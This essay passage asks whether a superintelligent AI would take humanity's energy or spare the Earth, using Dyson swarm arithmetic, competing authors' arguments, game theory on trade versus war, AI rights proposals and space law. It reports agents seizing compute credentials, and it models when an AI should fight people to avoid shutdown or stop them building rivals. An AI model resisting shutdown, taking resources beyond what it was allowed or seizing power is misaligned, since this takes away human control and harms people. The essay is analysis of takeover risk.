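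Even an agent that sought computing time for its own sake would be far from having its own energy supply. A chip quota is a database entry. An agent with the right password can change it in seconds, and its owner can change it back just as quickly. Hugging Face cancelled the agents' credentials and locked them out. By then many had already stopped, probably because something outside their control had shut them down.

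An energy source requires land, equipment, usually a grid connection and, for now, people to install and repair it. No agent in these experiments had to plan such a project or work on it for years. Taking computing time also need not add to the energy supply, since ROME mined with chips that somebody was already powering. An agent that took over a thousand chips drawing 700 watts each would control 0.7 megawatts, about a thousandth of one per cent of the average power that data centres use.

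Money is the most plausible link between the two. An agent with enough cryptocurrency could rent more computers, buy electricity or pay people to build a solar farm. It would still need someone willing to sell to it, and the authorities could freeze its accounts or refuse it a grid connection.

*The Energy Society* (2026) brings simulations a little closer to real energy use by making agents use up a budget as they think. Everything an agent writes reduces its budget, and the agent stops operating when the budget runs out. However, the budget is still a number in a program, and the paper uses the word "survival" only as an analogy.

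None of these experiments can distinguish between the two arguments about energy, because none lets an agent choose between a supply that people depend on and one that nobody uses. A better test would offer both and steadily increase the unused supply. It would support the separation argument if agents stopped taking from people once they had plenty, and the displacement argument if they kept taking from both supplies. The test would also have to continue after the agents had finished their task, to see whether they kept gathering. Even then, a more capable system might leave people's energy alone only because it recognised the test.

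## If most energy lies beyond Earth, would machines leave people theirs?

Machines that did not care about people at all and always sought more energy would probably take people's energy too, however much they had elsewhere. But an AI that cared even slightly about people might spare the Earth, because doing so would take very little of a space industry's energy. The dispute is therefore more about how likely an AI is to care about people, and what exactly it would care about, than about how much energy space holds.

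### Grass above the treeline

Ugo Bardi, an Italian chemist, makes one of the fullest cases for separation in a 2026 essay he wrote with the help of the AI system Claude. He starts from a 1934 experiment by the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause, who put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, into one flask with one food supply. One species died out. Under the general rule, which biologists call competitive exclusion, two species that depend on the same limited resource cannot coexist indefinitely.

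The rule doesn't require either side to want anything. Developers copy the AI models that perform well and discard the rest, which Bardi regards as a kind of evolution, though people still do most of the selecting. He expects AIs and people to compete for land, which AIs would cover with solar panels and people need for growing food, so people risk being "paneled out". In the extreme case, panels would cover the whole planet and nothing living would survive.

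Up to this point in his essay, Bardi argues that machines would displace people. He then describes a limit, which he compares to a treeline. Trees shade out grass wherever both grow well, but above a certain height on a mountain it is too cold for trees, so the grass survives. Bardi expects a similar boundary between machines and people, partly because solar panels work badly in some places where people can live. Clouds cut their output by 40% to 60% in wet tropical forests, and the Sun is low beyond about 60 degrees of latitude. He puts 30% to 40% of the Earth's ice-free land in this category. The other reason is that he estimates a panel in space would be ten to fifteen times as productive as one at a good site on the ground, though Google's figure is up to eight times. Machines with a limited number of panels would therefore put most of them in space and keep only a modest presence on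 Earth to mine materials that are rare elsewhere.

The treeline is the weakest part of the analogy, because trees cannot grow above it, but machines could put panels over a cloudy forest, as Bardi concedes. This would be worth doing if they had panels to spare. A panel that, in an average place, takes a year to collect the energy used to make it might take two years under heavy cloud, and could then run for another twenty. A shortage of equipment would keep machines out of the forest at first, but an industry that doubles every year or so will eventually have enough.

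The refuge is also a poor place to grow food. Crops need sunshine too, and much of the world's grain comes from open plains in North America, Ukraine and northern China, where solar panels work fairly well.

Even if the boundary held, people would lose a great deal. Bardi expects AIs to mine whatever minerals people have left in the ground, while a smaller human population recycles the ruins of its old cities and runs on wind and geothermal power, perhaps living as farmers. He thinks AIs might protect the climate because living cells make some useful compounds better than any factory could. He also expects them to be merciful, like the Hain, an ancient people in Ursula Le Guin's novels who help younger species and never rule them. He rightly calls this part of the essay highly speculative, since the behavior of a fictional people is not evidence of how AIs would behave.

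### Machines that feed themselves

In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, the science journalist Andréa Morris (2025) gives a reason for separation that would apply even if machines never left the Earth. Morris borrows two terms from biology. A heterotroph, such as a person or a fungus, lives by consuming other living things. An autotroph, such as a tree, makes its own food from sunlight or simple chemicals. Today's AI systems depend on human power grids, hardware and data, and Morris believes they also learn from people to treat resources as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

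On this view, a sufficiently capable AI would redesign itself as a "superautotroph", moving from grids and fossil fuels to scattered solar panels, nuclear fusion, artificial photosynthesis or some undiscovered source. It would fight if attacked and stop when the danger had passed, because destructive conflict is "an unnecessary detour".

This argument has some merit. An AI with its own power supply would have one less reason to control people, since they could no longer switch it off by cutting the power. And an AI that takes effort into account will build a new solar farm if that is easier than seizing an old one from people who will defend it.

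But plants are an awkward model for peaceful coexistence. Morris accepts that they compete for light and water, though less aggressively than animals compete for prey. A beech tree can kill the grass beneath it without attacking it. And if people could not resist, machines could take their land with little conflict, so avoiding conflict would give them little reason to leave it alone.

Morris gives another reason to expect restraint. Nobody knows what conscious experience is or how to reproduce it, so an AI couldn't tell what knowledge it would lose by destroying people. A rational AI would therefore keep them as a precaution, and keep them free, because minds under coercion would produce less of what made them worth keeping. The argument depends on the AI valuing that knowledge more than whatever else it could do with the Earth. Even then, the AI could preserve human experience by keeping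 only a few thousand people, without leaving them the Earth's resources.

### Taking both

Nate Soares, who with Benson-Tilsen proved the theorems about agents that strip regions they don't care about, answers arguments for separation in *But why would the AI kill us?* He argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would not need to choose between the Earth and the Sun. It can "just harvest both" as long as each yields more energy than it takes to exploit.

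An AI system that consumed all the plants and other living matter on Earth's land would gain roughly 1.5 × 10²² joules, based on Benson-Tilsen and Soares's estimate of the energy they contain. That would meet present human energy demand for about 25 years, but the Sun gives off the same amount in 40 millionths of a second.

So the Earth's living matter would be a valuable resource for machines whose industry was about the size of humanity's, but a negligible one for machines that had surrounded the Sun. The same goes for mines, factories and power stations. Machines would start out on Earth, so they would find its resources useful first. The abundance of space therefore protects people least at the beginning, before machines can reach much of it.

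Soares argues that even a small early gain could have lasting value. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so a machine that starts slightly sooner can get to a few more of them. He adds that an AI could kill everyone without touching the biosphere, by enclosing the Sun or taking it apart.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with money in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, a little under half a billionth. The same fraction of the roughly $170 billion that the French businessman Bernard Arnault had is $77. Arnault could give a stranger $77 without noticing, but his wealth alone is no reason to expect that he would want to.

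If developers could make an AI want people to live, Yudkowsky continues, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The separation argument therefore depends very little on the size of the solar system.

This reply seems right for an indifferent AI whose goals always favour more energy. It doesn't settle how small a share of energy the AI would give up by sparing the Earth, and that share isn't quite half a billionth.

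### The price of a gap in the swarm

Yudkowsky's fraction is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance:

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

where R is the Earth's radius, 6.4 × 10⁶ metres, and d is its distance from the Sun, 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. This counts only the light that lands on the Earth. A Dyson swarm might have to give up much more to let that light through. The larger figures below are not Yudkowsky's. They are fresh calculations for a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun, a = 5.8 × 10¹⁰ metres, which is where machines that dismantled Mercury might well put their collectors.

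Suppose first that the Sun were a single point of light. A hole that moved with the Earth would then take up the same 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the swarm. If the swarm could not open and close holes, it would have to leave a belt permanently open along the Earth's whole path. A narrow belt extending r on either side of its centre line covers r/a of a sphere of radius a. Here r is the Earth's radius scaled down to Mercury's distance, R × a/d, so the belt covers R/d of the sphere, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

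But the Sun isn't a point. Anyone who looks up from the Earth sees a disc, and the swarm would have to leave all of that disc uncovered, or the Earth would get only part of its light. The Sun's radius, S, is 7.0 × 10⁸ metres, more than a hundred times the Earth's. Light from the whole disc converges on the Earth, and where it passes through the swarm the beam has a radius of

r = S × (1 − a/d) + R × a/d ≈ 4.3 × 10⁸ metres

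A hole of that radius covers (r / 2a)², or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm, and a permanent belt covers r/a, or 0.7%.

| What the swarm gives up | Share of the Sun's light | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that lands on the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A hole that follows the Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| A permanent belt, if the Sun were a point | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | $7 million |
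| A permanent belt, for the real Sun | 0.7% | $1.3 billion |

The energy machines would give up to spare the Earth's sunlight can therefore vary by a factor of more than ten million, depending on how they do it. The belt is a clumsy method because every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's path, so orbiting collectors could not stay out of the belt. They would have to turn edge-on at each crossing. Collectors that can do that might as well turn only when the Earth is directly behind them, which reduces the belt to the moving hole.

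The moving hole also wastes light, because only about one part in 30,000 of what passes through it reaches the Earth. More collectors farther out could catch most of the rest, if they stayed out of the line between the Sun and the Earth. Mirrors could do still better. The swarm would open a much smaller hole, and large mirrors beyond it would gather the spreading light and steer it to the Earth. With perfect mirrors, the machines would again give up only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. Real mirrors would absorb some of the light and some would miss the Earth, so the machines would give up a little more, and they would have to build and aim the mirrors.

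Moreover, until the swarm is nearly complete, leaving the gap doesn't reduce the energy collected, because the collectors that would have filled it can catch just as much light elsewhere. If the swarm doubles every year, it is only half finished a year before the end, so for decades even an indifferent AI would have no reason to shade the Earth in particular. Once the other places were filled, the AI would have a good reason to do so. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a collector takes under three days to capture the energy used to make it, so filling the gap would be worthwhile almost at once.

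Leaving the Earth its sunlight would not be enough to keep it habitable, because nearly all the energy that a swarm collects ends up as heat. If a complete swarm radiated that heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about 1,360 watts per square metre of infrared light, as much power as sunlight brings now. The planet might therefore not freeze when the swarm closed, as Soares expects it to, but it would be dark, and crops can't grow on infrared. If the swarm left a gap for sunlight but still radiated its heat evenly, the Earth would get roughly twice the energy it gets today and become far too hot for people.

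This problem would arise long before any shortage of light. A swarm 1% complete would add about 3.4 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface, and warm the planet by about one degree before climate feedbacks. The swarm would still have to double almost seven times to be complete. Machines could prevent the warming by keeping their radiators edge-on to the Earth or by building a heat shield. Either would take planning and material more than energy, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to do it.

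A gap would not help either if machines wanted the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years of the Earth. To avoid harming people, machines would have to find another way to light and warm the Earth before taking the Sun apart to save its fuel, or wait until nobody lived there.

### The price of waiting

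An AI that spared the Earth from the beginning would also lose time, because it could not freely use the nearest mines, land and factories. If it started with a thousandth of the industry it could otherwise have used, it would be ten doublings behind. That is a delay of ten weeks if industry doubled every week, or ten years if it doubled every year.

Two AI safety researchers have guessed how long keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI. Paul Christiano, in a comment on Soares's essay, guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that it would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

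Neither shows how he got the figure, and both are a little optimistic if Binder is right that a fully automated economy would double about once a year. At that rate, a month's delay is equivalent to starting with only about 6% less industry. Avoiding most of the Earth's farmland, rivers and cities could easily reduce the starting industry by more than that. A month is more plausible if machines multiply much faster, or if they can start somewhere people don't mind, such as a desert. An industry that grew fast on Earth would also reach the waste-heat limit sooner. Christiano thinks industry wrecking the climate is a more likely and more important danger to people than a Dyson swarm.

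Whether a delay matters depends on how far ahead the AI looks. A year is about one part in five billion of the ordinary life the Sun has left, and ten years is one part in 500 million. For an AI that planned to spread across the galaxy, the gap in its first swarm would hardly matter, because that swarm would surround one star among a few hundred billion. The late start would matter more. Greenblatt reasons this way to estimate that sparing people would probably use up well under a billionth of everything AIs could eventually reach. Christiano puts the share between a billionth and a trillionth.

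An impatient AI would lose more by waiting. If it valued each year's energy 5% less than the previous year's, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4% of everything it valued, millions of times more than a billionth. A month would also matter to an AI racing others. If each doubled in size every year, an AI that waited a month would end up about 6% smaller than an otherwise equal rival that had not.

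### Would a slight concern be enough?

Christiano accepts that an AI with no concern for people might kill them for their resources. But he argues that sparing people would take so few resources that even a tiny preference about them would outweigh the gain, so the debate should be about whether AIs would have such a preference. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100. People spend far more than that on protecting wildlife, respecting gods they don't believe in, and many other causes that most of them hardly think about. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, with room for some small concern about the civilisation that made it.

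This exposes a weakness in the comparison with Arnault. He has no particular connection with the stranger who wants $77, and there are billions of strangers. Only one civilisation would have built the AI, which would have learned most of what it knew from that civilisation's writing. That doesn't prove the AI would care about people, but helping them would be a less arbitrary choice for it than giving a stranger $77 would be for Arnault.

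Greenblatt gives rough estimates, assuming that AIs have already taken power against their developers' intentions. He sees an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Together, these imply about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. After some adjustments, he puts the chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity at about 25%. Other causes, such as violence during the takeover, raise the expected death toll to about half of all people, with a 25% chance of extinction.

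He describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and the result depends almost entirely on the 85% estimate. A commenter on the post put it at no more than 10% to 15%. Using 15% instead lowers the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough from about 70% to 12%. No experiment can show which estimate is closer to the truth. Some current models do give things up for others. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, shared its last energy with another simulated agent in most trials, but it had almost nothing to gain by refusing.

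The form of the concern matters as much as its strength. The same reader imagines an AI that loses one point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from eight million stars. Suppose it could spare them by giving up a billionth of the stars it expected to use. If it expected to use the 200 billion or so stars of one galaxy, it would give up about 200 stars to spare them. If it expected to use a billion such galaxies, it would have to give up about 200 billion stars, so it would let people die. This is another example of Thorstad's "rapid swamping". Christiano's argument works best if an AI gives some *share* of its resources to people's welfare, so that the amount grows with its resources.

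Even then, an AI that cares only slightly about people may do little to protect them. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little motivation to spare people might boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could use as little as a trillionth of its resources. Eight billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, so an AI trying to keep them alive with as few resources as possible would not leave them a whole planet's sunlight. They would need more than 800 gigawatts of sunlight, because growing food wastes most of the light that falls on the crops, but still only a small part of what the Earth receives. The argument from slight concern is therefore a better reason to expect people to survive than to expect them to keep the energy they have.

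Greenblatt gives another reason for doubt, which doesn't depend on malice or greed. People and organisations are very bad at acting on priorities that are tiny, need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work, because they never get round to them. He thinks a vast automated industry might be better at this, but that it could still fail in the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that an AI would pick up a little of every value it reads about, a tendency they think is a human quirk. If an AI did pick up some concern for people, they expect its other preferences to distort that concern. Even people who love nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might want to make some changes first.

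They also list ways an AI could "care" about people getting what they want and still ruin them. It could grant every wish without safeguards, including someone's wish for the end of humanity. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It could decide that nearly all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. They conclude that the right kind of concern is a narrow target, which developers are unlikely to hit if they rush.

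This is persuasive about whether people would *flourish*, but less so about whether they would still have sunlight. Several of the futures on the list, including the one stuck in the 2020s, contain living people on a habitable world. Leaving people their energy is also easier than giving them a good life, because an AI can leave the Earth's light and temperature alone without understanding what people really want. But an AI with strong views about how people should live would be unlikely to leave the planet alone. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* illustrates the disagreement with two views that could both be right, held by members of a weaker species about to meet humanity. One hopes that humans will let them get on with their lives on a trillionth of the universe's resources. The other is sure that humans will have strong opinions about what the weaker species' society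 should look like.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as survival. In the discussion below his essay, Soares says it is moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but if it built an improved imitation of humanity to suit its own tastes, he would count that as killing people. He also says repeatedly that his essay concerns only an AI that is utterly indifferent. He and Christiano largely agree about that case but disagree about how likely it is. Christiano thinks an AI takeover has about an even chance of killing billions of people. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Neither estimate rests on a measurement.

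### When each argument holds

The answer changes as the machines' industry grows. The table covers only an AI that people cannot stop. It leaves out trade and the danger from rivals, either of which could change the answer.

| Stage of the machines' industry | Indifferent AI that always wants more | AI with a slight, lasting concern for people |
|---|---|---|
| Still mostly on Earth | Takes any land, fuel and power that repays the effort | Spares them only if it will accept a delay |
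| Growing in space, with plenty of room | Has better uses for most of its equipment, but may overheat the Earth | Leaves the light alone and has to manage its heat |
| Surrounding the Sun | Closes the gap | Leaves a gap, uses mirrors, or moves people somewhere cheaper |

The separation argument holds even if the AI feels no kindness toward people, provided its goals are limited and it can meet them more easily in space. For an AI without such limited goals, the argument also holds while equipment is scarce and sites in space are plentiful. Bardi's treeline describes that period fairly well. The period might last decades at one doubling a year, or less than a year at one doubling a week.

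For an indifferent AI with unlimited goals, the displacement argument holds both early and late in the process. The early stage is more dangerous for anyone alive at the time. Even an AI with a slight concern for people might not spare them then, when doing so would slow it down the most, though it would later have readily given up a small share of the Sun's energy.

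## Would machines with more energy trade with people, fight them or ignore them?

Machines would have good reason to trade with people as long as people could supply something the machines needed. After that, an AI that did not care about people would either ignore them or fight them, depending more on whether they could threaten it than on how much energy they used. An AI with abundant energy might have less reason to take human power stations, but people could still build a rival AI or try to switch the first one off.

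### What could people sell?

Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or 10 repairs, while a person can produce one of either. Each repair takes time the AI could have used to make ten designs, but the person could have made only one. If the AI gives the person five designs for a repair, it ends up with five more designs than if it had done the repair itself, and the person ends up with four more than if they had spent the hour designing. The person has what economists call a comparative advantage in repairs, because they give up fewer designs to do one, even though the AI is faster at both jobs.

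Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers better than people could, but steering repair robots would take computing time it could use to find primes. It might therefore hire people to do the repairs and give them a vaccine formula in return. The better the AI became at finding primes, the more it would gain by hiring people to do its other work.

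This works only if the AI is short of something that people don't need. An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

A rough calculation shows how badly people could lose out. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland for each person. If that land received an average of 170 watts of sunlight per square metre and solar panels turned a fifth of it into electricity, they would produce about 1,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Suppose the person fed by that land works eight hours a day at a job that a one-kilowatt robot could do equally well. To machines that were short of energy and nothing else, the work would be worth the 8 kilowatt-hours the robot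 would have used, which is enough to rent about ten square metres of the land. Counting the energy needed to make the robot and the panels would narrow this roughly two-hundredfold gap, but probably not close it.

Comparative advantage still holds in this example, because the person can still find work, but it doesn't guarantee a wage high enough to live on. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point about horses, which people sent to glue factories when their work no longer paid for their hay. He adds that European settlers could gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them. A seller also needs a buyer who can't get the same thing more cheaply elsewhere. *Its Favorite Things*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

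More energy for machines could help people. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and then run short of chips instead of energy. It would then value the field less and might value human work more. But making chips takes energy too, and on Earth the waste-heat limit could keep energy scarce however much fuel or sunlight the machines had.

Machines could outbid people for land even if they never stole anything. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity from that fifth of a hectare would bring in about $48,000 a year before subtracting the cost of the panels, more than three times the world's yearly output per person. A farmer who owned the land could lease it to the machines and live well, but a farm worker who owned nothing would lose a job and might have to pay much more for food.

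### Why fighting often doesn't pay

Many animals that could harm one another leave one another alone. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. People protect bees, which pollinate crops. They swim around jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and they hardly think about plankton. Rival companies, and even rival gangs, usually look for new markets rather than try to destroy each other, because attacks provoke retaliation.

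A superintelligence might behave the same way. It would be better at fighting than any animal, but also better at trading and avoiding trouble, so greater ability alone would not make fighting more attractive.

Like Schmidhuber's ants, these animals show that being able to destroy something is a poor reason to do it, but they are much weaker evidence of how often peace would last. Forest animals whose land people turned into farms are a fairer comparison. Bees are safe partly because nobody has a cheap replacement for them, and neither bees nor plankton could build a competitor to humanity.

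A better argument for peace is that war destroys what the two sides are fighting over. Salib and Goldstein suppose that an AI and humanity each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of their combined resources. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each more than 40%. The argument holds even if people would probably lose, as long as they could do enough damage first. They might threaten to destroy their own power stations and factories if they were losing, as retreating armies have burned their own crops. This threat would matter far more to an AI whose industry was mostly on Earth than to one whose industry was mostly in space.

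### Would legal rights for AI systems keep the peace?

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that present law pushes people and AIs towards war. An AI is its owner's property, and the owner may delete it at any time. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has reason to replace it and the AI has reason to resist. They represent the choice with these scores:

| | People leave the AI alone | People attack |
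|---|---|---|
| AI leaves people alone | 3,000 each | AI 0, people 5,000 |
| AI attacks | AI 5,000, people 0 | 1,000 each |

The AI and people each score more by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Signing a peace contract would not help, because no court could enforce it against the winner of a war.

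Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. People and AIs could then make small trades that courts could enforce. In the model, each trade gives both sides 3 points, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have won by a surprise attack. A simple right not to be deleted would be less reliable, because people would give up something valuable by honouring it, and AIs would expect them to stop honouring it.

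Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones. They say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed to make peace the better choice. But if each trade were worth 0.1% less to both sides than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000 points, and a surprise attack would still score higher. Frequent trading would make the discount on each trade much smaller, but only if people still had something worth buying. Even in the original model, an AI that expects people to attack should attack too, so rights make peace possible only if each side expects the other to keep it.

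Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between groups of people. Salib and Goldstein cite Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other and where there is less religious conflict today. But merchants in those cities could not replace their trading partners with cheaper machines, as AI systems might.

The proposal is also meant for AIs of moderate power, which could lose a war against people and could gain from trading with them. If an AI could win at almost no cost, Salib and Goldstein say, rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." An AI with most of the Sun's output could probably win that easily. Rights might even help an AI become that powerful, since it could spend its earnings on power stations and chips until it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein would try to prevent this with legal duties, such as keeping records of its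 computing and not improving its own abilities without human oversight. A cap on the energy an AI may own would serve the same purpose, and inspectors could check it fairly easily on Earth, where large power stations are hard to hide.

According to Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark worry that rights would stop people from switching off a dangerous AI. Alexander and Simon reply that American law already allows the authorities to restrict people's freedom to protect the public, for example by quarantine or detention before trial. Suspending an AI and storing a complete copy of its state would be a similar restriction, although deleting it would be harder to justify. An AI with only the rights of a company would not raise this difficulty,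 because a government can dissolve a company.

This answers the critics well, but it creates a problem for Salib and Goldstein. If a government can dissolve an AI whenever it likes, the AI has less reason to rely on its contracts. Alexander and Simon suggest that when survival is at stake, only the stronger rights of a natural person, which no government may revoke, might reliably secure cooperation. They do not think today's language models qualify for such rights and do not recommend building systems that would.

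*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and the computing resources it needs to exist. It considers the objection that a superintelligence might accept this agreement only until resisting became safer. It replies, in part, that AIs would want the agreement to protect them from one another. That is a good reason for AIs to keep an agreement among themselves, but they could leave people out of it. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an online post sympathetic to Salib and Goldstein's idea, admits that giving rights to AIs that show signs of misalignment seems risky and would probably be very unpopular.

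### Why might an AI with plenty of energy still fight?

An AI loses everything it could have done with its energy if people switch it off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI with no concern for people should fight to remove this risk. The AI gets a reward r in each period it operates, values each period's reward at γ times that of the period before, and faces a probability p of shutdown in each period. Its two options are worth:

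Cooperate: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Fight: γr / (1 − γ) − C

where C is the cost of fighting. Suppose that each period is a year, the risk of shutdown is 1% a year and γ is 0.99. Cooperating is then worth about 50 years of reward, and fighting is worth 99 years minus the cost. So the AI should fight if doing so costs it less than about 49 years of reward. If the risk of shutdown were only 0.1% a year, the threshold would fall to about 8 years. With no risk of shutdown, the AI would have no reason to fight.

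Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes fighting look more attractive than it is. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, an AI facing the 1% risk would need about a 51% chance of success, even if fighting had no other downside.

More energy could make such an AI more willing to fight. Suppose the AI cooperates because fighting would lose it 100 years' worth of its present reward. If ten times the energy brings ten times the reward, and fighting takes no more effort than before, the AI could make up that loss in 10 years, and fighting becomes worthwhile. But the new energy may also put the AI beyond people's reach, which would remove the risk of shutdown and with it the reason to fight. The most dangerous time would therefore be when the AI has a lot to lose and people can still switch it off. People might then fear an attack and strike first.

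Besides switching an AI off, people could threaten it by building a rival. If they had built one superintelligence, they could build another, which might compete with the first for every asteroid and star. Suppose an AI controls all of the Sun's output, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that people will build a rival that takes half of it. The AI's expected loss is about a thousand times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Such an AI could have a much stronger reason to stop people from building a rival than to take their energy.

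It might not have to kill anyone to do so. It could take over the chip factories, watch every large data centre, or give people safe AI systems so that they had less reason to build their own. With abundant energy, it could easily do all of these. But its precautions would have to work for as long as people survived, and some people would try to get around them. An AI indifferent to people might decide that killing them was simpler, while one that cared about them even slightly would have a reason to keep up the precautions instead.

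The table below uses these considerations to score each option for an indifferent AI. V is how much the AI values what people hold, T is the loss it expects from leaving them able to threaten it, C is its expected loss from fighting, including the risk of defeat, and G is its gain from trade. Ignoring people scores −T, trading with them scores G − T, and fighting them scores V − C. The scores assume that victory ends the threat and that trade leaves it unchanged. The numbers in the table are invented.

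| Situation | V | T | C | G | Ignore | Trade | Fight | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI needs human factories and technicians | 30 | 20 | 80 | 25 | −20 | 5 | −50 | Trade |
| The AI has its own industry in space, and people cannot threaten it | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | Ignore |
| The same, but people could build a rival | 1 | 20 | 5 | 0 | −20 | −20 | −4 | Fight |
| The same, but people accept checks that make a rival unlikely | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −4 | Ignore |
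| People cannot threaten the AI, and fighting is almost free | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | Fight |

Fighting is the best choice when V + T is greater than C + G. Abundant energy in space may reduce V, but it can also reduce C by powering better weapons, and G by letting the AI run its own factories. It does not by itself reduce T. In the middle three situations, it would be most useful for people to convince the AI that they would not build a rival, although letting it check would also mean giving up much of their independence.

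### Bargaining power without taking anything

Even a machine that takes no energy from anyone can leave people worse off when the two sides bargain. The table extends Salib and Goldstein's example to other odds. The two sides divide 100 units, and neither will accept a deal worth less than it expects to get from war.

| AI's chance of winning | Units destroyed by war | AI expects from war | People expect from war | People's share in a peaceful deal |
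|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 90% | 20 | 72 | 8 | 8 to 28 |
| 99% | 20 | 79 | 1 | 1 to 21 |
| 99% | 2 | 97 | 1 | 1 to 3 |

If the AI used its new energy to build robots and weapons, its chance of winning a war might rise from 50% to 99% without it taking any human power stations. Peace would still be better than war for both sides, but people might have to accept a very small share. Better weapons might also reduce the damage a war would do, which would lower the most that people could hope to get.

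People who saw this coming might attack while the odds were even, unless they trusted the AI to offer more than it had to later. At even odds they could expect 40 units from war, but once the AI's chance of winning reached 90%, they could hope for at most 28 from a deal. The AI would know this and might attack first.

The growth that worsens people's odds could also make them willing to wait. If the total grew tenfold, a share of 8% to 28% would be worth 80 to 280 units, far more than the 40 they could expect from war today. But people would get that share only if they could threaten the new wealth. If they could damage only what was on Earth, the AI would have little reason to share its wealth in space.

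Cheap energy could make people dependent on the machines that sell it. Suppose machines in orbit sold electricity to a city at half the usual price, and the city closed its own power stations. The machines could later threaten to cut the supply unless the city handed over land or stopped inspecting their factories. The city could protect itself by keeping its old power stations ready, but it would have to pay for them every year, even when it didn't need them.

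### Who may claim resources in space?

The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Under the treaty, all countries may use space freely, but none may claim the Moon, an asteroid or any other part of space as territory by occupying it, using it or any other means.

The treaty is unclear about whether a company that mines an asteroid owns the ore. Under a 2015 American law, American citizens and companies own what they mine, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have put such mining under international rules, but none of the leading space powers has ratified it.

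Sunlight is harder to fit into these rules. A single collector claims no territory and leaves plenty of light for others, but a complete Dyson swarm would leave almost none, which looks a lot like claiming the space around the Sun by using it. The treaty also requires countries to act with due regard for one another's interests, and darkening the Earth would plainly break that rule, though no court has ruled on either question.

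The treaty binds governments, not companies or AIs. Each government must authorise and continually supervise what its companies do in space, and may have to pay for damage that objects launched from its territory cause to other countries. If American law let an AI own property, the AI might be able to claim ore as a mining company does, but the American government would still be responsible for the AI's activities.

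This gives governments a chance to restrain machines while every machine in space still has to leave the Earth on a rocket. A government could refuse to allow a launch, or allow it only if the machine has an off-switch, a limit on self-copying, or radiators that face away from the Earth. But a company could look for a more lenient country, and any country can leave the treaty by giving a year's notice.

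Later, the law would depend on machines choosing to obey it or on people being able to force them to. The treaty gives a country jurisdiction over the objects it launched and registered. It is unclear how far that would extend to a machine that other machines had built out of an asteroid. In Moravec's story of the bankrupt company, the country that launched the original factory would still be legally responsible for it, even if nobody there could switch it off.
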